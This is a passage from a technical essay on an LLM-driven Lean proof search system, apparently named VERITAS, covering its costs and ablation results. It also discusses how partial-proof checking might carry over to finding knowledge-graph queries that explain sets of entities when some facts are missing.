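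The search solved 37 more problems with one model and 53 more with the other. It cost $0.77 and $1.36 in model fees, compared with $0.67 and $0.89 for the initial five proofs. Acharya and colleagues did not test spending the same amount on more independent proofs, so the comparison is not at equal cost. The closest test was a baseline that outlines proofs and fills the gaps with automated tactics, without showing the model Lean's feedback. Six rounds solved only two and four more problems, for $1.87 and $2.69, so more attempts without feedback would probably have added little.

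Removing the tree of partial proofs barely changed the totals, which is surprising because the tree is the part most like DARK's copying of tokens from a winning draft. The system did use the tree, since 16 of the 37 extra proofs and 23 of the 53 began with steps from an earlier failed attempt. But a model with its failed attempts in its input can also generate the good steps again. DARK's network has no record of its earlier drafts, so it may depend more on the tokens it keeps.

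Checking more often did not help either. A baseline in which the model wrote one proof step at a time, receiving Lean's response after each, solved 209 and 193 problems and cost about three times as much as VERITAS. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the difference of three problems could easily be due to chance.

### From proofs to explanations

Some of this should carry over to knowledge graphs, because exact search can test part of a query much as Lean tests part of a proof. If the right query joins its conditions with "and" and the graph is complete, every condition must return all the observed entities. For Denmark, Norway and Sweden, "Nordic Council member state" passes this test, but "land border with Finland" fails because Denmark has no such border. The test would have immediately rejected the Finland condition in the highest-scoring draft from the opening example.

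A condition can pass the test and still be wrong. In the example with six people, "works at the hospital" covers all three observed people but doesn't belong in the best query. Proofs have the same problem, since a step can be valid without helping to complete the proof. The test also fails for queries with "or", where each branch needs to cover only some of the entities.

Missing facts cause more trouble for queries than for proofs. If 20% of the facts are missing at random, a correct condition covers all four observed entities only 41% of the time, so a test that requires all four would usually reject it. Accepting any condition that covers at least three of the four raises this to 82%, but also lets in more wrong conditions. Proofs don't have a comparable problem because Lean checks them against definitions and axioms that are all available.

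Proof search can stop once Lean accepts a complete proof and an audit of its axioms finds nothing wrong, because the formal statement is then proved. But when a query scores 1, dozens of other queries may score 1 as well. Results from proof search are therefore better evidence about how quickly a loop like DARK's could find a matching query than about how often that query would be the right explanation.
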